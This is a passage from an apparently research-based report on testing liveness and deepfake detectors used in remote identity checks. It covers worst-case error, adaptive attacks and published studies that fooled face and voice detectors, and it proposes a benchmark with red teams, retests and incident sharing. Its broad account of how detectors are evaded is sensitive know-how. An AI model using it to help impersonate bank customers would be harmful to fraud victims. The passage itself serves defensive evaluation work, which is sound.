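Even the success rate of the worst species can understate how often an attacker would succeed by picking a different fake for each victim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends finding the best attack for each item before averaging over the items. FIDO's limits for face verification allow eight of the 14 species to each include one fake that always works. If each of those fakes copied a different person, an attacker could reliably impersonate eight of the 15 people in the test, or 53%, and the product would still pass. A table of results by species couldn't rule out this extreme case.

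Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who can work out which input causes it needs only one attempt.

### What happened to defences against adversarial examples

Machine learning researchers met this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically pictures, altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They proposed many defences, tested them on the attacks then known and reported good results. Other researchers then designed attacks for each specific defence, and most of the defences performed far worse than reported.

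Carlini and colleagues drew up rules for testing after seeing this happen repeatedly. The rules require the defender to begin with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can say what would disprove the defender's claim. For example, if a vendor claims that its product "stops deepfakes", a single missed deepfake disproves the literal claim, but nothing can disprove it if the vendor may declare every miss out of scope.

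*UiAs* (2026), a paper on detecting masks with radio and sound waves, defines its attacker more precisely. The attacker can make a detailed 3D mask from public pictures and see whether the system accepts it, but can't tamper with the sensors or inject false signals. Fooling the system with an injected signal therefore wouldn't refute the paper's claim, though a buyer might still want to know whether it works.

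In an adaptive attack, the evaluator tries to defeat the defence by any means the threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues call testing with attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that if the developer changes the defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack must account for the change. Following this rule takes a lot of work for a vendor that updates its detector every few weeks.

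Testing a defence with adaptive attacks doesn't always show that it will withstand them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from three leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, a practice that was almost unknown in 2017 but had become nearly universal. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. They reported on every defence they had originally selected, so they didn't simply pick the failures.

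The later attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used existing tools. The original evaluators had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. A buyer who reads that a laboratory "used adaptive attacks" should therefore ask what the laboratory changed for the product being tested.

These results don't carry over directly to liveness detection. The evaluators knew everything about each defence and could change individual pixels. An attacker who injects video may have that much control over the picture, but one who holds a tablet up to a camera doesn't. The evaluators' task was harder in another way, because they had to keep their alterations very small. An identity thief can change a video as much as he likes, provided it still matches the victim and passes the check. The finding that applies best to liveness detection is that developers who sincerely tried to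 break their own defences missed attacks that outsiders found.

### Recent results for face and voice detectors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the pattern for deepfake detectors, although none tests a complete liveness product. They also show that results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) altered pictures to mislead five published face detectors in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a benchmark from the technology company Thales. They prepared the alterations on substitute detectors that resembled the target to different degrees.

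| What the attacker's set-up shared with the target | Success, strongest of three methods | Success, average of three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detector design and dataset | 99.6% | 85.7% |
| Dataset only | 89.8% | 68.7% |
| Detector design only | 65.1% | 53.0% |
| Neither | 66.7% | 55.8% |

Limited knowledge clearly hindered the attacker, but the strongest method still succeeded on two thirds of the pictures when he had neither the detector's design nor its dataset. These figures are hard to convert into an APCER because they count every altered picture the detector got wrong, including some it would have got wrong without the alteration. Serrano and colleagues also appear to have trained all the substitutes and targets on the same collection, so the attacker probably has an advantage even in the last row.

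Serrano and colleagues then retrained the detectors on altered pictures. One form of retraining cut the attacks' average success rate from 86% to 16% in the first row, but only from 56% to 54% in the last. A vendor that retested its product on the attacks it had trained against would see a large improvement, while an attacker working with other data might hardly notice a difference.

Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on misleading fakes that other researchers had already published. The best detector was 81.9% accurate. Two others scored 66.0% and 61.8%, and the remaining four scored between 48.7% and 54.8%, close to chance. One of those four had reported 100% accuracy on earlier data. Some of the drop may come from the change of dataset. Nobody had tailored these fakes to the seven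 detectors, so an attacker who did might fool them more often.

Shahjahan and colleagues also propose a defence, which raised the best detector's accuracy from 81.9% to 97.15%. They tested it on known attacks and acknowledge that attackers can adapt to a defence. It has not yet been tested against an attack designed specifically for it, and Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly used such attacks to bring down similar figures for other defences.

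Voice detectors give the clearest example of the gap between average and worst-case error. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) altered recordings in 17 simple ways and submitted them to commercial detectors without knowing how the detectors worked. The table shows how many fakes three of these detectors missed in a collection with many recent speech generators. The averages come from the paper's published accuracies.

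| Commercial product | Missed, unaltered fakes | Missed, average of 17 alterations | Missed, worst alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| System I | 6% | 20% | 87% |
| System II | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| System III | 0% | 11% | 52% |

A buyer who saw only System I's average would expect it to catch four in five altered fakes, but an attacker who found the right alteration would get past it nearly every time. System II looks much safer here, but on an older collection of fakes it had the highest worst-case rate of the three systems, at 43%. Each rate comes from at most 200 recordings, so small differences mean little.

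Müller and colleagues set the strength of each alteration at random. An attacker who tuned the strength could do better, but might do worse if they also had to sound natural to an employee or match a customer's voice. A fourth commercial product called most recordings fake even when nobody had altered them, which is another example of why miss rates should be reported with BPCER.

Retraining helped in this study too. Training one open-source detector on all 17 alterations raised its average accuracy on altered recordings from 81% to 95%, and its accuracy on the worst alteration from 51% to 80%. Accuracy on unaltered recordings stayed at about 99%. The detector was still much less accurate on the worst alteration than on average, even though it had trained on all of them.

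*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) found voice detectors vulnerable in tests on five datasets. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review, describes detection as a moving target and calls for adaptive tests as well as tests on new datasets. Firc and colleagues found the same problem with live challenges, where an action that exposed earlier face-swap tools may provide less evidence against newer ones.

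*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes an automated search that the voice company Resemble AI runs to find weaknesses in its own detector. The paper calls ordinary robustness tests "passive" because they measure performance under a fixed set of conditions. The search generated 17,405 combinations of everyday audio processing from eight recordings and discarded 72% for making the speech unintelligible or changing the voice too much.

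The 100 combinations with the largest effects all made genuine speech look fake. For this detector, the search therefore mainly found ways to get honest callers rejected, which matters to a bank but isn't the weakness an impersonator would look for. Resemble AI trains the detector on the combinations the search finds, then runs the search again.

Tramèr and colleagues maintain that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Proteus* doesn't really contradict them, because the program searches a list of alterations that people wrote. It can find a bad combination much faster than a person, but it can't use an alteration that isn't on the list.

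### Secret attacks and open designs

Testers keep their attacks secret to stop developers from tuning products to the test. Tuning can distort a result even when the developer is honest. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tries them all on the same 150 attacks. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will typically miss only three attacks, or 2%. The vendor may then release that version, believing it is better than the others.

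A secret test set prevents developers from tuning their systems to it if they get few chances to learn from it, as in NIST's 2023 test and LivDet-Face. Vendors can tune more easily to FIDO's test because they get the attack recipes in advance.

Security engineers tend to distrust secrecy because designs leak, employees change jobs, and attackers can learn a good deal by watching what a system accepts. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the defence.

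Hiding test attacks from vendors doesn't conflict with this principle, which is about hiding defences from attackers. A tester can keep the attacks secret and still give the attack designers full knowledge of the product, though testers rarely do. NIST's secrecy stopped vendors from preparing for its attacks, but NIST assembled those attacks without studying the 82 prototypes it would receive, so they weren't tailored to the products.

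Secrecy also makes a test harder to criticise. Outsiders can't check, for instance, whether two of NIST's undisclosed attack types are nearly the same. Secret attacks also lose their value once they leak or criminals switch to other methods.

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret inside a product if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A random challenge meets both conditions, because the service draws a new one for every applicant and the attacker gains little from knowing the full list. A detector that works only because attackers don't know which flaw it looks for is much harder to defend on these grounds, because the vendor has to build another detector once they find out.

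### What a live service adds

Most real attackers have less access to a system than a laboratory does. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks that rely only on a system's answers can need more than 100,000 queries. No bank would allow one applicant that many, and FIDO expects a service to stop a user after five transactions. Serrano and colleagues also consider attacks that need many queries infeasible in many real settings. A service can slow attackers further by hiding its scores, since they learn much less from a bare rejection than from a score that rises or falls.

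The benefit of limiting tries depends on what the attacker wants. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success and the limit is five, an attacker impersonating one particular victim succeeds about 10% of the time. An attacker who just wants any account can move on to other identities, and with five tries on each of ten identities, the chance of at least one success is 64%. The limit also does little against someone who prepares a fake using a similar detector elsewhere and needs only one try at the bank.

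Other fraud checks can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose checks on the device, network and documents stop 90% of the attacks that pass the liveness check, independently each time. A 2% chance of success per try becomes 0.2%, and the chance of success in 20 tries falls from 33% to about 4%. But if the attacker has a fake that always passes the liveness check, the chance is still 10% per try and about 88% in 20 tries. Real checks aren't independent. A blocked phone will usually stay blocked, which helps the bank, but an attacker careful enough to beat the liveness check may also have found a phone that the device check accepts.

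*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for managing the problem through this kind of system design. Its review of supposedly real attacks found that academics had carried out some of them without any malicious purpose, and that a real attacker would have gained nothing from others. This is a fair criticism of much of the research, but it's less persuasive for remote identity checks, where a successful attacker gets a bank account.

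Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, say abundant evidence suggests that actual attackers use simple tactics instead of computing gradients. Computing gradients means using a model's internal workings to calculate which changes would mislead it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for software that detects network intrusions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, also doubt that attackers of face verification systems have full knowledge of the model, because companies seldom publish its details.

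Verigram's data on injection attacks give this view some support. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues could identify the virtual camera in 734 of 2,812 attack sessions, and in 710 of those it was one of four ready-made programs. In the other 2,078 sessions the camera's name was missing or unfamiliar, and some attackers had evidently made the small adaptation of disguising it. The sample therefore shows that ready-made tools are common, but provides little evidence about the attackers who took more care.

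An attacker with simple tools can still do harm, because he can adapt by switching from one to another. In the example with 20 species, the attacker needs no technical skill and only has to notice which program got him in. Fixed tests are a better guide to attackers who use whatever program they already have. There may be many of these attackers, but a service can't assume they won't try other programs once their usual one stops working.

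Laboratories adapt their attacks too. ISO/IEC's two-phase method for presentation attacks recommends improving fakes that fall short, and the injection draft requires laboratories to try attacks that the vendor didn't list. But a laboratory works alone for a few weeks. Suppose a working attack exists, and each day of searching has an independent 1% chance of finding it. A laboratory that searches for 30 days has a 26% chance of finding it. If ten criminals each search for 30 days, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them finds it and can sell it to the others.

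Cost also limits how thoroughly laboratories test. In Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other*, Schuckers suggests that testers might leave out the highest level of attack because testing it is very expensive and perhaps only a nation-state would use it. Leaving it out is sensible for a service whose likely attackers are ordinary fraudsters, as long as such attacks stay expensive.

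### What each protocol can support

The main protocols differ in how closely they imitate an attacker who learns.

| Protocol | Knowledge and feedback | Tries | Freedom to change the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO presentation test | Tester can match some fakes to the product's technology and sees whether it accepts them | 10 per fake, with the service's own limit off | Some choice of species, but fixed numbers of fakes and tries |
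| Injection test at the upper levels | Tester studies the vendor's account of its defences and may get inside information | No fixed number | Broad, within about 25 to 30 person-days |
| NIST's 2023 test | Attacks ignore the individual product | 1 per stored sample | None |
| Research competitions | Organisers usually choose attacks before seeing the entries | Usually 1 per stored sample | Little or none |
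| Tests on later generators | Generator makers probably ignore the detector | 1 per clip | None |
| A vendor's own search, as in *Proteus* | Vendor sees its own detector's scores | Thousands | Any combination from a fixed list |

All of these results also become outdated. Tests on later generators are the best way to keep the attacks current. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* tests one frozen version of its own detector, dated 15 April 2026, so readers can tell which later attacks it couldn't have trained on. A vendor's own search for attacks can be even more current, but outsiders usually have to rely on the vendor's account of the results.

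A FIDO certificate is evidence that one version of a product, at one threshold, accepted no more than the permitted share of fakes that the laboratory made from recipes the vendor knew. The test allows more tries than some real services do, which makes it stricter, but the extra tries repeat the same fake, so they don't show what would happen if the tester spent a month improving it.

A pass at the upper injection levels comes closest to a claim about adaptive attackers. It means a skilled team, with a stated amount of time and information, found no attack that it could repeat within the certificate's rating. This is stronger evidence than a low miss rate on fixed videos, provided the report shows that the team tried to adapt. It doesn't rule out such an attack, and the 26% in the example above illustrates how easily a competent team can miss one.

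The NIST test compares products on the same attacks, and its secrecy makes those comparisons more trustworthy. The DHS tests do much the same, although a tester could adjust a mask during live sessions with active products. Neither can show which product would resist a determined attacker longest, because the product with the best average may also have the weakness that is easiest to exploit.

Competition results support claims about methods. A poor result in ASVspoof 5 is especially informative because the test includes altered speech. A good result is weaker evidence, because nobody designed the alterations to defeat the winning entry. Tests on later generators can show that a detector still works on tools its developers had never seen, as long as the makers of those tools weren't trying to beat it. A vendor's own search for weaknesses supports the claim that the vendor looked for them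 and retested the ones it fixed.

After testing under any of these protocols, a vendor can truthfully say who attacked which version of its product, for how long and with what knowledge, and whether any attack succeeded. The results don't support an undated claim that the product "resists adaptive attacks".

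## What a sound adversarial benchmark would require

A benchmark that combined features now found only in separate tests would let a vendor make a limited claim about adaptive attackers, valid as of a stated date. DHS, the UK government and the European Commission have published plans or rules that cover some of these features, but none has proposed the full combination. The combination described here, including the sample sizes and timetable, is therefore an inference from how earlier tests worked and where they went wrong.

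### A claim that a test could refute

The evaluator should first write down what the product is supposed to do and against whom, because "stops deepfakes" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that version 6.2 of an app, at its normal threshold on five listed phones, misses fewer than 1% of attacks from each of 12 attack species. It would also state that the attacker is trying to impersonate a particular customer, has five tries and learns only whether each one succeeded.

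The security target in the ISO/IEC injection draft comes closest to this and takes fairly little work to write, but the vendor may write it.

EU banking rules handle this better. Large banks must regularly let skilled teams attack their live systems in threat-led penetration tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs these tests and follows TIBER-EU, a framework from the euro area's central banks. Before the attack, a threat intelligence company typically spends about four weeks studying the bank's exposure and likely attackers. This company must always be external, and the testers and the authority's test managers comment on its draft.

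A sound benchmark for liveness detection would set one threat model for each use, such as opening bank accounts in a web browser, and apply it to every product sold for that use. A bank about to rely on a product needs to know which of the attacks in the threat model it was never meant to stop, though some vendors will object to including those attacks.

### Separate scores for each defence

A single pass mark can hide an untested content check, as injection certificates show. The benchmark should therefore report four scores.

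| Score | What the tester does | Defences under test |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation detection | Shows fakes to a genuine camera | Liveness check |
| Delivery-path detection | Injects new, genuine videos of consenting volunteers | Source checks |
| Content detection | Supplies generated faces as files | Content checks, with source checks off |
| Whole system | Attacks by either route | Everything, including the face match and the limit on tries |

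Using genuine videos for the delivery-path score means that nothing in the picture is fake, so a content check has no forgery to find.

Parts of such a benchmark already exist. ISO/IEC 30107-3 separates the liveness check from the full system, the 2025 combined face challenge supplied its digital fakes as files, and RIVR-2 has separate benchmarks for presentation attacks and deepfakes. The UK government is also building a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors. Home Office minister Jess Phillips (2026) listed its criteria in *Disinformation*, a written answer to Parliament. They include accuracy, false positives and false negatives, "resilience to adversarial attacks", and usability for investigators who handle large volumes of material. The framework mostly provides a content score designed for police and government users, so a bank would still need the other three scores.

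The tester has to attack the whole system to measure how often attacks succeed, because the miss rates of separate checks can't be multiplied unless the misses are independent. Suppose source checks miss 5% of injected videos and content checks miss 20% of generated faces. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the videos that get past the source checks carry the most convincing faces, up to 5% of attacks succeed, and if they carry only poor ones, possibly none do.

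The main burden falls on the vendor, who must build a test version that accepts files. That version may behave differently from the product on sale, so the laboratory should run some of the same attacks on both. The test version would also be very useful to a criminal, so the laboratory should keep it on its own machines and delete it afterwards.

### A stable attack set and a fresh one

Measuring a trend requires attacks that stay the same. The government tests can't show a trend because the attacks, the entrants and the limits all changed between rounds. A laboratory with a fixed set of stored fakes could test every new version of a product on them at the same BPCER. The vendor would have to deposit each version with the laboratory, so that the laboratory could also test old versions against new attacks.

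Reusing the same files also makes small changes easier to detect. The comparison between two versions depends only on the files where they disagree. If a new version misses eight fakes that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the versions were tested on different files, the difference would have to be far larger to be as convincing.

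Vendors could tune their products to the test files. Even if the laboratory reports only totals, a vendor that submits a version every month can keep whatever changes raise its score. To detect this, the laboratory could hold back half of the files and use them once a year. If a product has improved much more on the regular half than on the reserved half, its developers have probably tuned it to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

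The second set has to change, because a stable set can't measure performance against new face-swap programs. DF26, with its dated generators, is a good model for it. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a practical safeguard, which was to give participants the test material without labels and only 24 hours to process it. Even with this short deadline, the competition attracted 337 participants and 57 final submissions.

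Keeping up with new generators is the harder problem. *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), an account of the 2025 DHS rally by the document-checking vendor Microblink, dates the testing from July 2025 to January 2026. Five of the seven generators in DF26 came out in those months, so a set chosen at the start would have missed most of them. Singal reported in October that DHS plans to repeat its tests regularly. If each round also kept some attacks from the previous one, DHS could tell whether results improved because the products got better or because the attacks got easier.

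Someone also has to choose which new generators to include, and the most publicised ones aren't necessarily those that criminals use. A rule written in advance would help. For example, it could require that half of the new generators come from the quarter's most widely used public tools and half from recent fraud cases.

### Experts who can change the attack

Neither set of files includes an attacker who learns, so the benchmark needs a team that studies the product and changes its attacks, within stated limits on time, money and inside knowledge.

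Threat-led testing is the best existing model for this part. The European Commission calls for at least 12 weeks of active attack on live systems. One tester working full time for 12 weeks would put in 60 days, twice the 30 person-days that a High injection evaluation may take. In the earlier example, where each day of searching has a 1% chance of finding a working attack, doubling the time raises the chance of finding it from 26% to 45%, so the tester would still be more likely to miss it than to find it.

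Several of the banking rules would suit liveness tests well:

- The attack is covert, because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. This matters wherever employees review selfies or conduct video calls.
- If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them information or access, called a "leg-up", with the authority's agreement. A liveness team that can't inject anything could ask the vendor to switch off the source checks and then spend its remaining weeks on the content check.
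- Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack together and may try alternatives. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) confirms that this joint work, known as purple teaming, is now mandatory.
- Institutions must bring in outside testers at least every three tests, which limits how long they can rely on their own staff.

The model also has limits. A threat-led test covers people, processes and technology across a whole institution, and the bank selects which critical functions to include. Testers may never attack the selfie check if deceiving an employee is easier. The test is also meant as a learning exercise, so it produces an attestation and a repair plan rather than an error rate that buyers could compare.

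Such a test is also expensive. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a company's compliance guide, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 and a duration of 9 to 14 months. The guide gives no source for these figures, and testing one liveness product should cost less than testing a whole bank. Still, few vendors would pay for such a test after every update.

The Commission warns that live tests can cause crashes and lose or disclose data. An identity test could also open an account in a real person's name, so the team should imitate only people who have consented, and the bank should be ready to close the accounts immediately.

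A team that finds no weaknesses may only lack skill. Hiring two teams that don't communicate gives a rough check on how many weaknesses they missed. If one finds six, the other finds five, and two are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 ÷ 2, or 15. Together they found nine, which suggests that about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses first.

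### Genuine users on ordinary phones

The benchmark must measure false alarms at the same threshold as missed attacks, on the phones customers use. DHS already comes close, and its 2025 liveness test also measured user satisfaction with the active systems. Biometric Update reports good satisfaction rates for five of the six. One of those five, Idemia's, had a 93% rate even though it took 23 seconds on average, so a slow check doesn't necessarily annoy people.

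Suppose a laboratory recruits 1,200 people, divided evenly between two sexes, three age groups and three skin-tone groups. If the software wrongly flags 12 of the 600 women, their measured BPCER is 2% and the true rate is probably between 1% and 3.5%, which is precise enough to be useful. But each of the 18 combinations, such as older women with dark skin, contains only about 67 people. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be above 4%. The laboratory would notice if the software failed badly for one combination, but could easily miss a moderate problem.

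Testing each volunteer on five phones would show how much the device matters without requiring more volunteers. Recruiting is slow, so an annual test seems realistic. Volunteers who have agreed to come to a laboratory may also persist where a customer at home would give up, so a service should compare the result with the share of its own applicants who fail or abandon the check.

### How many attacks the test needs

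The earlier calculation for zero misses also gives the size of the test. To show at 95% confidence that a product's miss rate is below p, the tester needs n independent attacks without a miss:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 attacks without a miss.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Attacks per species, with no misses | 12 species | 12 species on each of 5 phones |
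|---|---|---|---|
| APCER below 3% | 99 | 1,188 | 5,940 |
| APCER below 1% | 299 | 3,588 | 17,940 |
| APCER below 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 179,700 |

If one live attack takes three minutes, including setup and recording the result, one tester needs about 22 working days to run 3,588 attacks. Proving the same claim separately on five phones takes about 112 working days. A vendor that updates its detector monthly would replace the version under test before a single tester had finished with the first phone. More testers would finish sooner, but the total labor cost would be the same.

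The attacks also have to be independent, so the 299 attacks should ideally imitate 299 different people. This is feasible for generated video, because the 1,200 volunteers could consent to let the laboratory imitate them. Making 299 custom silicone masks would probably cost too much, so the laboratory should make as many as it can afford and publish the weaker limit that results.

Requiring no misses would also fail many good products. A product with a true miss rate of 0.1% for every species, a tenth of the claimed rate, has only about a 3% chance of getting through 3,588 attacks without a miss. Allowing one miss per species raises that chance to about 36%, but the same level of proof then requires 473 attacks per species instead of 299, or 5,676 in total. Allowing two misses raises the chance to 73% and requires 628 attacks per species, or 7,536 in total. A scheme that fails few good products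 therefore needs even more attacks or a weaker claim, such as a 3% miss rate.

Finding a serious weakness takes far less work. If a new face-swap program gets past a detector 18% of the time, as in the earlier example of a dated-attack table, 20 attacks have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, and a tester could run them in an hour. This suggests running small tests often to catch large failures, and the full test once a year.

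| When | Test | Size | Tester time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every software release | Content check on the stable set, run automatically | 3,588 files | Very little |
| Every important new generator | Quick live screen | 20 attacks | 1 hour |
| Every quarter | Four new generators, whole system, one phone | 396 attacks | 2.5 days |
| Every year | 12 species, whole system, one phone | 3,588 attacks | 22 days |
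| Every year | The same species on four more phones, at the 3% standard | 4,752 attacks | 30 days |
| Every year | Expert team | No fixed number | 60 days |

The live tests and the expert team take about 120 days of work a year for one product, not counting preparing the fakes or testing genuine users. A scheme with 20 products would need a sizeable permanent staff. It could save money by dropping the four extra phones, but that would be risky given the 2024 DHS results.

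### What the results should look like

A usable result includes, in a few lines, the software version, the threshold, the phones, the test dates, the release date of the newest generator and BPCER by group. For the worst species, it also includes the number of attacks and how many the product missed. For example, if a product missed 4 of 299 attacks from its worst species, the measured APCER is 1.3% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3%. The result should also include how long the expert team worked, what it knew, what help it was given and what it achieved.

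Laboratories already collect most of this, and FIDO requires the full report to include the worst species, so publishing it would take little extra work. The worst figure needs careful interpretation, because even if the true rate were 1% for all 12 species, the worst of them would typically show about six misses in 299, or 2%, by chance. The laboratory should test that species again with new fakes before anyone concludes it is a weakness, and publish both results.

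### Named or anonymous vendors

DHS kept vendors anonymous in 2025 but plans to name them in RIVR-3. The rally's document-check results show most clearly why vendors should be named. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the seven systems met the security target and a different one met the usability goal. A bank using one of the other five can't learn from the published results that its system met neither.

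Voluntary disclosure fills only part of the gap, although some vendors do disclose poor results. Aware, an American biometrics company, revealed two entries, and Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that its passive one missed the threshold for stopping attacks. Such candour deserves some credit from buyers, because vendors otherwise have good reason to stay silent.

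Naming vendors in the results may drive weak ones away, which would make the average product look better than it is. Large buyers could prevent this by requiring a recent named result from every bidder. Vendors could also get 90 days to repair their products before publication, with results listed for both the original and repaired versions.

The UK is much more secretive. When Phillips was asked whether she would publish an evaluation of the government's framework, she replied that the framework itself would not be published because it could help adversaries bypass defences. Yet *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the February 2026 announcement, says the government will use the framework "to set clear expectations for industries". *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, a government case study from the same month, says the results are expected to set new standards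 for companies.

These aims conflict if companies can't read the rules they have to meet. The attack samples and the details of each product's weaknesses should stay secret, but the government could publish the definitions of the error rates, the number of attempts and the pass marks, since these would be of little use to an attacker.

### Expiry dates and retests

iProov's FIDO certificate lasts three and a half years. If a troublesome new generator appeared every six months, as in the earlier example, seven would arrive before it expired. Threat-led tests can be almost as far apart. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) gives the minimum for significant banks as one every three years.

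An expiry date is easy to administer and lets vendors budget for the next test, but it isn't tied to what attackers are doing. Retests triggered by new attacks fit the problem better but are harder to run fairly, because someone must decide which attacks count, and a rival could report trivial ones to put a competitor through repeated tests.

A scheme could have every certificate expire after a year and also require a larger test within a month if a product misses two attacks in a 20-attack screen of one species. A product with a true miss rate of 1% would trigger the larger test less than 2% of the time, while one with a rate of 18% would trigger it about 90% of the time. Until the larger test of that species is complete, the public entry would show the date of the newest attack that the product has passed. Buyers could then judge whether a ten-month-old test is still good evidence for a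 source check and, separately, for a content check.

### Who pays the laboratory

Vendors usually choose and pay the laboratory that tests them. The laboratory has a reputation to protect, but it also wants repeat business. Mayhew (2026) reports in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* that the number of qualified laboratories is increasing. Buyers may gain from the added competition, but vendors also get more chances to find a lenient laboratory. If each laboratory has an 80% chance of failing a weak product, a vendor that quietly tries three has a 49% chance of at least one pass.

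A public register would largely solve that problem. The vendor would have to register each test before it starts, and the entry would remain even if the vendor abandoned the test. This would cost almost nothing and wouldn't require changing who pays for the tests.

Public funding removes the vendor's influence more completely. NIST charged developers nothing in 2023, but its test ran once, for two months, and a benchmark with quarterly updates needs money every year. A levy on vendors would provide that money, and the scheme would assign the laboratory. The levy could be a heavy burden for small companies in a market that DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a British government study, calls "nascent".

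Banks could also share the cost of a test. The EU rules for threat-led testing allow several institutions to run a pooled test, with one of them in charge of the documents and common risks. If 20 banks that use the same liveness product split a €500,000 test equally, each would pay €25,000. They would be paying to find weaknesses in a product they depend on, so they would have less reason than the vendor to want a clean result. In threat-led tests the bank pays too, but the authority validates important decisions, including the choice of testers.

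### Sharing attack samples and field incidents

The refreshed set will be only as good as its information about real fraud. Banks see the attacks first, but they have reasons not to disclose them. An incident report embarrasses the bank, may draw scrutiny from its supervisor, and could teach other criminals what works. A recording of the attack may also show the face of a victim who never agreed to have the recording shared.

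DHS has started to address the supply of samples with the "deepfake data sharing" part of its rally, but Newsroom America's summary of the announcement omits who will receive the data and under what conditions.

Different people need different amounts of detail about an attack. The public could see its type, the month it first appeared, and the number of attempts and successes among all sessions. The taxonomy from Persona and the University at Buffalo, which Singal covered in September, could supply common names so that two banks don't report the same attack as two new ones. The affected vendor should get enough detail to repair the product. Only vetted evaluators need the sample, and vendors can send them their software instead of receiving the files, as they did for NIST's test.

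Once evaluators have identified the program behind an attack, they can often use it to recreate the attack with a consenting volunteer's face instead of the victim's. The copy should carry many of the same traces as the original, although it may lack some that came from the criminal's equipment. Evaluators could check for such differences by comparing how often the same detector misses the originals and the copies, and then delete the originals.

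A short delay before publication gives the vendor time to repair its product. The delay needs a deadline, because otherwise the vendor could keep an attack secret from other banks for as long as the repair takes. After perhaps 30 days, the product's other customers should learn that the attack exists and which temporary measures reduce the risk, even if the repair isn't finished.

The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the people managing a threat-led test of a bank supervise that bank while the test runs. An incident-sharing body could apply the same separation by having no power to punish the banks that report to it. Banks could then discuss a failed check with the evaluators without giving evidence to the officials who decide on fines, though they would still have to meet any legal duty to report fraud elsewhere.
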